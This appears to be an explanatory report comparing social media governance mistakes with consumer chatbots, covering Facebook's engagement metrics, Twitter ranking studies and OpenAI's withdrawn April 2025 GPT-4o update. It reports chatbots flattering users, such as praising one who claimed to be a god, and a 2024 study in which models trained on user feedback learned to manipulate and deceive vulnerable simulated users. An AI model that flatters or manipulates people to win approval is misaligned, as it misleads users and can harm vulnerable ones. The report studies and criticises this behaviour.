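# Social media governance mistakes and their repetition in consumer chatbots

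## Social media governance and consumer chatbots compared

Platform governance covers who sets the rules of an online service such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, who measures its effects on users, and who can check what the company reports about itself. For most of social media's history, each company did nearly all of this for its own service. It wrote the content rules and designed the software that chooses what each person sees. It also held the only complete record of what users did, so outsiders depended on whatever it chose to publish. Governments, courts and independent researchers slowly gained a role.

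The same questions now arise for consumer chatbots, which are conversational AI products that companies offer directly to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Many writers have warned that these companies are following the same path as social media companies. How well the warning applies depends on how similar chatbots are to social media and on what counts as repeating a mistake.

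### From self-regulation to lawsuits and the Digital Services Act

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Facebook launched under that protection in 2004. In 2009 it replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity, according to *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), an opinion article by Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel. Twitter and YouTube made similar changes.

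Social media companies responded to growing criticism with measures of their own. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) lists several from Meta, Facebook's parent company: a button that explains why a user is seeing an ad, a website about how its algorithms work, and an Oversight Board of outside experts that rules on disputed content decisions. Critics promptly set up a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence.

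Leaks and scandals then revealed information that voluntary disclosure had not. In 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to testify before the US Senate. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents, including the company's studies of Instagram and teenagers.

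The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022. The act sets duties for online services, and the largest services have the strictest duties. They must assess systemic risks and undergo a yearly independent audit. Systemic risks are harms to society that a large service may cause or worsen, such as harms to minors, health or elections. The duties for very large services took effect for the first group in August 2023, and the act has applied in full since February 2024.

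The United States has relied more on courts. Congress has passed no law specifically on social media, and states began legislating on it only within the last three years, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. In 2026, a New Mexico case produced a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California case. More than 1,400 school districts have also sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, though their claims are still allegations.

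Lawmakers have moved faster on chatbots than they did on social media. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few weeks after the EU adopted the DSA. JCOTS counted 16 American states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, and by late September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion a week. ChatGPT took less than four years to reach a billion users and Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years for Facebook, which cannot be right because Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012. ChatGPT's billion were weekly users, a stricter measure than the monthly one Facebook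 used, so the real gap is probably wider.

About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey that JCOTS cites. In 2025, Pew found that 64 percent of teenagers used them.

Some of this use is personal. Companion chatbots are designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or role play, and the best-known examples are Replika and Character.AI. They have far fewer users than general-purpose chatbots. In Pew's 2025 survey, 9 percent of American teenagers used Character.AI and 59 percent used ChatGPT. But people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Of the people who told the UK's AI Security Institute that they used AI for this purpose, only 5 percent used a chatbot sold for companionship.

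JCOTS concludes from such figures that a legal distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful. A law that covered only companions would miss most emotional use, but the conclusion goes a little far because the two kinds of product have not behaved alike. JCOTS also describes a study in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the companions.

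### Metrics, experiments and rewards

An engagement metric is a measure of how much people use a product, such as time spent, clicks, messages or return visits. Companies often report daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day.

A social media feed can rank posts by predicted engagement. For each candidate post, software estimates how likely the user is to like it or comment on it, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, and adds up the results. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 15. A family photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A political insult with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The insult ranks first because of the weights the company chose, even though nobody there selected that post.

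Companies tune such choices with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a product and compare how they behave. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is very likely an effect of the change. But a team learns only about the outcomes it measures. If it counts return visits for two weeks, it will learn whether people came back, but not whether they slept worse or got bad advice.

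Chatbot developers have another means of control, the reward signal, which is a score used in training to make a model more likely to produce highly scored answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about an 88 percent chance that A is preferred. Developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds towards answers that score well.

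People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The training rewards raters' approval of single answers, not how often users return, so JCOTS conflates two measures when it describes the method as optimising for engagement. The two measures are more closely related when a company adds its users' own thumbs-up ratings to the reward, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

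### Differences that limit the comparison

Appel compared generative AI and social media on 21 features and marked 12 of them as shared. For example, both record what users do, adapt to them over time and hide how the software reaches its decisions. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the remaining differences are mostly of degree. But the features are not equally important, and some of the nine that differ directly affect who can be held to account.

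The plainest difference is that a feed ranks other people's posts, while a chatbot writes the content itself. Because no third party wrote the words, it is harder for the company to disclaim them. Appel points out that chatbot developers moderate mostly before the user sees anything, through training and refusals, whereas platforms mostly remove posts after publication. This gives developers a kind of control that social networks lack, but it is imperfect because even developers cannot predict how a model will answer a given prompt. Congress wrote Section 230 for words that somebody else had posted, and Appel counts liability among the open questions for AI.

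Outsiders can also see less of what happens on chatbots than on social media. Journalists and academics can trace a rumour on X through public posts. A chatbot conversation has one human participant, and unless that person or the company releases it, nobody else knows what it contained. Moderation is also hard to spot, because a model that avoids a subject may produce an ordinary-looking reply, whereas a deleted post leaves a gap. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 chat messages from only 19 people, all of whom had reported severe psychological harm. Such a study can show in detail what went wrong for those 19 people, but not how common such cases are. Direct messages and personalised feeds on social media are private too, but researchers can at least study the public posts.

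Harm from a chatbot can reach many people without being shared, because a company gives everyone the same model. A flaw in training can turn up in millions of separate conversations on the same day. The company can also withdraw the model in one step, whereas a social media platform cannot withdraw a rumour that way. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) counts virality among the attributes that AI has in common with social media, but its example is a network of more than 1,100 automated Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT, where Twitter spread the text that the chatbot supplied.

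Extra minutes of use are worth less to a company that charges a flat subscription fee than to one that sells ads. A subscriber on a flat fee brings in the same revenue with five messages as with five hundred, and each answer uses computing time. The company still benefits from habitual use, since people cancel services they never open. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That total includes business plans, so the number of private individuals who pay is lower. Most users do not pay, and OpenAI began showing ads to people on the free tier in early 2026, so Appel's observation that AI companies preferred subscriptions is already dated.

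Another of Appel's contrasts is also weakening. A feed loads new content for as long as the user scrolls, while the chatbots of 2024 answered a prompt and then waited for the next one. But OpenAI's newer agent, Dots, keeps working on tasks over time without a new prompt for each step.

### Arguments over the analogy

Schneier and Sanders base their case on five attributes of social media: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising has since come to chatbots, as they predicted. Lock-in also carries over, though it works differently. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. ChatGPT doesn't have that hold on its users, but an assistant that has learned a user's habits and history is hard to leave, and a user who regards it as a friend may not want to. The comparison is weakest for virality, for the reason already given.

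Brady and Finkel focus on the business model. When advertisers pay for a free product, revenue depends on attention, and design decisions drift towards whatever holds attention, without anyone intending harm. They do not dispute OpenAI's assurance that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, but they worry that advertising will gradually change the product as a whole. This is a reasonable forecast given the history of Facebook, but they offer no measurement of ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the ads began.

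Chatbots may also have a stronger hold on people than feeds do. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* reports that Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, and five students audited 59 chatbots and found steep growth in how often the chatbots disclose things about themselves or express emotion. Hilbert's explanation is that intimacy gets users to share more data. The audit measured what chatbots write, so it doesn't show companies' motives.

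There is a real case that chatbots do better than social media on accuracy and polarization, which Brady and Finkel present before arguing against it. They cite a Financial Times analysis in which language models favoured mainstream science and scholarship, while social platforms reward outrage and fringe voices, and experiments in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The design of the two products gives some reason to expect this difference. Social network users whose angry posts collect likes learn to post more of them, whereas a private chat has no audience to give likes.

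Brady and Finkel reply that the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were instructed to challenge people with evidence, and that a product built to please would do the opposite. This is a good answer to the experiments but a weaker one to the Financial Times analysis, which they can counter only with the general finding that current models are sycophantic. Both findings can be true, since a model may give the scientific consensus to a person who asks a neutral question and still back down when someone pushes. It is an open question whether chatbots in ordinary use leave people better informed than feeds do, and the answer could change with the next model.

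### When a mistake counts as repeated

A chatbot company repeats a social media governance mistake when it makes the same kind of decision under the same kind of incentive, after the risk has become known and while a workable alternative exists. All four conditions must hold. This test is narrower than a general comparison of social media and chatbots, which can't settle whether a mistake is being repeated because anyone can choose the similarities or differences that suit their view.

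In 2009 Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one ordered by popularity, and its incentive was advertising revenue. It could have kept the chronological feed. But Brady and Finkel write that the platforms did not intend to polarize anyone, and there was little research on the risk in 2009. On those facts, the change was a failure of foresight. Keeping engagement-based ranking after the evidence had mounted was a separate and worse decision. A chatbot company that lets engagement metrics guide its product today is in the position of the later Facebook, because it can study what happened on social media.

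Similar harm alone does not meet the test. Teenagers have come to harm after long use of social networks and after long use of chatbots, but in a given chatbot case the cause may be behaviour that nobody at the company foresaw or knew how to prevent. Such a case may still involve negligence or a new mistake. A case can also meet the test before anyone has proved harm, which is useful because the research linking social media itself to poor mental health remains unsettled, as JCOTS acknowledges.

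Knowledge is usually the hardest condition to establish. A complaint that an executive ignored warnings is an allegation until a court rules on it, and a verdict covers one set of facts and may be overturned on appeal. Internal documents and a company's own published account are better evidence of what it knew and when. It is easier to show that a workable alternative existed, because a competitor, or the same company a year later, has often adopted one. JCOTS argues, for example, that chatbot companies showed that protections for minors were technically feasible by introducing them voluntarily.

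## Growth metrics that decide which version is released

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 the company changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the personalised list that users see when they open Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation".

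Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who read internal memos for their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement. The two motives are compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

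Facebook's new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points for responses to a post, and the ranking software favoured posts that were likely to earn many points. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like was worth 1 point at launch. A reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, and so was a reshare without added text. A comment of at least five different words was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the poster and the person responding were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Ten such comments earned 300 points before this adjustment, the same as 300 likes, and 90 points after it if they came from strangers. The score was the same whether the people commenting were congratulating each other or trading insults.

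Facebook's staff chose these weights in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied how many more posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments. So the weights partly reflected what got people to post again. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the research looked limited because it did not seem to cover the content of posts and comments. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and run three tests on some of its users before launch.

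The change worked by the measures that Facebook watched. Time on the site fell at first, by roughly 5 percent according to Fortune (2018). Accepting that loss counts in the company's favour, because it makes money from ads shown during that time. But tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Metz cites a 2019 research note in which staff credited MSI with increasing revenue and even time spent in the News Feed during 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier drop unless time fell elsewhere on the site.

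In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. One Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

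Some of this evidence is weak on its own, because a political party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own tone, and angry reactions might collect on bad posts under any ranking. The staff claimed that Facebook gave publishers and parties a larger audience when they provoked people. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is a fair answer to the broader claim that ranking divided society, but doesn't address the staff's claim. Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018 also found that many users felt their feeds had got worse.

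Facebook adopted some fixes late and refused others. It counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed counting it as one like or not at all, but the company dropped the worldwide plan at the last minute. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero. Facebook could also demote a post that its software judged harmful by halving the post's score. Most posts scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion, so halving their scores could still leave them at the top of the feed.

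Staff also wanted to change how Facebook's software treated chains of reshares. It boosted a post if people further along the chain, who often did not know the author, were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, a smaller boost reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

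Under this rule, a change that made the feed less harmful could launch only if it did not reduce the engagement metric much. By then Facebook knew the risk from its own research and was already using the fix for some subjects. Its refusal to use the fix more widely, more than the 2018 launch, is therefore the mistake that a chatbot company could repeat.

The fear of losing engagement was not always justified. After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. That result concerns a single weight, however. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote an employee who wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off altogether.

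### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

A company can reply that people engage with what they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and for each tweet described the emotions involved and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

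The table gives the main differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds, in standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
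| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure it was the better version. Users slightly preferred its tweets overall to those in a chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection.

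Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted out of about twenty. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has its own bias, towards views they already agree with. A platform might do better because it can choose from far more than twenty tweets.

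The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on how much users disliked the other side. The Twitter results are therefore good evidence of what the ranking selected, but much weaker evidence of any lasting change in attitudes.

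*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap with a different method. It compared the values that 715 American users professed in autumn 2024, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, the values that X's algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

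Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values well, but posts they replied to matched them less well, presumably because many replies are objections. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which resembles Facebook's 30 points for a comment. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally.

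### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot company makes a comparable choice when it updates a model. It trains several candidates, tests the best ones on users and releases one. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented example because the company and its employees have described it.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that it was controversial when OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Some colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

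When training its models, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and gives each a weight. In the April update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Fresher training data and changes to the chatbot's memory of its users may also have contributed.

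A made-up example illustrates how a change of weight can have this effect. Suppose that a reward has only two parts, quality and approval. Answer A is frank and scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. Answer B is flattering and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

A: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

B: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

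B scores higher than A once *w*, the weight of approval, exceeds one third (0.6*w* > 0.2). At a weight of 0.3, A leads by 0.71 to 0.69, and at 0.4, B leads by 0.72 to 0.68. A modest increase in the weight therefore makes training favour answers like B, even if nobody decides that the chatbot should flatter people.

GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences before April too. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes at length a Wall Street Journal article that attributes much of the model's popularity to comparisons in which ChatGPT showed people two responses and recorded which one they preferred, millions of times a day. People liked the model more, but early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

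Researchers had already warned about this kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the study used 2024 models and simulated users, its results can't be used to estimate how often any current product behaves this way. They do show that average ratings can look good while a small group of users is treated much worse.

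OpenAI's engineers produced many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's account does not name HH or give return rates, but it lists thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure.

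The A/B tests were badly suited to catching the problem because they measured, in effect, whether users were pleased, which the training had already rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that its launch process had no test specifically for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

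OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning and overrode it. Even by OpenAI's account, its managers considered holding back the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users had responded well.

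OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. It replied "That's incredibly powerful" to another who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, according to Fortune. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

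The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused or whether a less flattering version would have prevented them. But the decision to return to GG had a known drawback and affected people for months, whereas HH was available for only a few days.

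### Whether people return because a chatbot is useful

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This reasoning has some merit, because people who get bad answers from a chatbot can easily try another one. A company that never checked whether customers came back would also know little about how useful its product was outside a laboratory.

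HH is the best evidence against relying on this measure. It brought people back more often than the alternatives did, and OpenAI decided within three days that it was a worse product. A longer A/B test might have exposed the flattery if users who found it irritating had tired of HH, but it would not have exposed the model's effect on people who had come to depend on its praise, because they would have kept returning. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may use chatbots more.

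Asking users what they want is a less reliable remedy for chatbots than for social media. People on Twitter engaged with angry political posts but, when asked, said they did not want them. A thumbs-up is much closer to the question that Milli and colleagues asked than to a click, yet it was part of what went wrong with GPT-4o. Unlike posts that make them angry, flattery is something many people sincerely like. A chatbot company therefore needs evidence besides the user's immediate reaction, such as the judgement of trained testers, or the user's own opinion weeks later of whether the advice was any good.

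A company can use better evidence without losing users. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large content platforms, who agreed that ranking posts partly by users' answers to survey questions can improve retention. It is less clear whether making a chatbot less agreeable would also improve retention, because the agreeable version did better in OpenAI's tests.

### Error, correction and the charge of repetition

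The April launch closely resembles Facebook's refusal in 2020. In both cases, staff saw a problem with the choice that a metric favored, and the company followed the metric. OpenAI could also have delayed the update with little downside. The general risk was already known. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was drawing on her work in 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology and some of its users became dependent on their companions.

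The incentive was also similar, though less direct. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, but OpenAI needed growth to justify its valuation and attract investors. On this evidence, the April launch meets the four conditions for a repeated mistake, although there is some doubt about how specific the internal warning was.

OpenAI then withdrew HH within days and published a long explanation on May 2, in which it called the launch "the wrong call". Facebook, by contrast, took about three years to cut the angry reaction from five points to zero, and the public learned of the internal debate only through a leak. A model is also easier to withdraw than a ranking system that publishers and political parties have adapted to. Even so, OpenAI explained the reward signal and admitted that it had gone against its testers, though it did not have to do either.

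OpenAI also promised to treat sycophancy, deception and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes try a model with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise is the opposite of the rule Zuckerberg gave Stepanov, but OpenAI applies it to itself and holds most of the test results that would show whether it is working.

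GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. Both comparisons concern people in distress, so they don't show how often GPT-5 flattered someone with an ordinary business plan.

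Platformer reported a large backlash from users when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o. If the company had chosen models only by return visits and approval, it would have had little reason to release a colder one. At a dinner with journalists that month, Altman said OpenAI would let people use ChatGPT largely as they wished but would try not to exploit those in fragile mental states, according to Fortune (2025).

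OpenAI nevertheless brought GPT-4o back as an option and retired it only on February 13, 2026. By then 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025. Some GPT-4o users complained that the guardrails in GPT-5.2, then the newest model, discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. By retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI accepted a loss of goodwill among some of its most attached users.

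### Targets after the rollback

Pressure to grow returned within two months of GPT-5's release. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

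Growth targets are ordinary in business, and the memo, as reported, contained no instruction to weaken a protection. The target is relevant because Turley linked the new model's safety to its poor reception, and Facebook's managers had likewise judged a protection by its effect on engagement. Altman had also announced in mid-October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky", and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. Choosing a tone is different from getting a flattering model by default, but a person who depends on flattery may well choose more of it.

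In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising (Fortune, 2025). In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o popular. Eight months earlier, a reward based on user feedback had contributed to the company's best-known failure. Using more feedback need not produce more flattery if the other reward signals are strong enough and the new tests catch what gets through, but it made the company more dependent on those tests. The pressure to grow did not ease, because OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

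OpenAI has since changed its main target to "time-discounted revenue" as it prepares to go public. Its president, Greg Brockman, set the new target in a memo to staff on December 3, 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Brockman called weekly users a "proxy" that needs a second step to become revenue. The company still plans to add weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

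This could weaken the incentive that favoured HH, since idle conversation with people who neither subscribe nor see ads brings in no revenue. For users who do see ads, the incentive returns in a more direct form.

The discounting, which makes money count for less the later it arrives, may matter as much as the revenue. At an illustrative rate of 50 percent a year, $100 earned two years from now counts as about $44 today. Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, although OpenAI will continue some long-term projects. Flattery can raise approval in a two-week test, while the resulting loss of trust may take years to reduce sales. A team that follows the new target closely would give that later loss less weight, unless the launch checks OpenAI promised in 2025 can still stop a release that looks profitable.

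## Advertising, personal data and features that prolong use

A company that sells advertising earns roughly the number of ads it shows multiplied by the average price of an ad. More use means more ads, because every extra screen or answer has room for another one. Personal data raises the price by helping the company show ads to people who are likely to click on them. Many advertisers pay only for clicks, so each showing earns, on average, the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose a kitchen shop bids $2 per click. If the company shows the ad to random users and one in 200 clicks, it earns an average of 1 cent per showing. If it shows the ad only to people who are planning a new kitchen, and 3 in 100 click, it earns 6 cents.

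A company can therefore earn more from a long and candid conversation, because it can show more ads during it and choose more profitable ones afterwards. Social media companies have had this incentive for years. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, published *A Look Behind the Screens*, a staff report on nine social media and video streaming companies. According to Retail TouchPoints, the report concluded that targeted advertising encourages mass collection of data and is "in tension" with users' privacy.

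### Facebook's promises of votes and control

In February 2009 users protested when Facebook rewrote its terms of service. In response, Facebook (2009) promised to put future changes to its main policies out for comment and, if interest was high enough, to a vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users voted. The principles published with the offer included "Ownership and Control of Information". Facebook kept control over the timing and rollout of products.

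No vote came close to the threshold. The first, in April 2009, needed about 60 million votes, roughly a hundred times the number cast (Associated Press, 2009). The June 2012 vote needed about 270 million to be binding, because Facebook by then had more than 900 million users. *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (Schaeffer, 2012) reports that 290,000 people had taken part a day before the vote closed, and argues that Facebook had designed it to fail. Facebook notified only the roughly 2 million people who had "liked" its governance page. Even if all of them had voted, turnout would have been about 0.2 percent. The ballot also asked people to choose between two long documents without a summary of the differences.

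Later that year Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. Its rules required a vote on any proposal that drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), and Facebook complained that this encouraged quantity over quality. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that 87 percent of the 668,125 voters in the last ballot, that December, opposed the changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 300 million users had voted. The changes that ended users' votes on data policy also let Facebook use Instagram data for advertising.

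Facebook had a reasonable argument that votes mattered less than they had in 2009. In June 2012 its vice president Elliot Schrage had pointed to a "new layer of accountability" from regulators, citing an FTC settlement that required regular privacy audits (Schrage 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

However, that settlement arose from charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. In its 2011 complaint, the FTC alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had made some information public, such as lists of friends, even if users had marked it as private, without warning them or asking for their approval. It also alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the FTC states that a complaint is not a finding. The settlement required Facebook to get users' express consent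 before overriding their privacy settings, and to have outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

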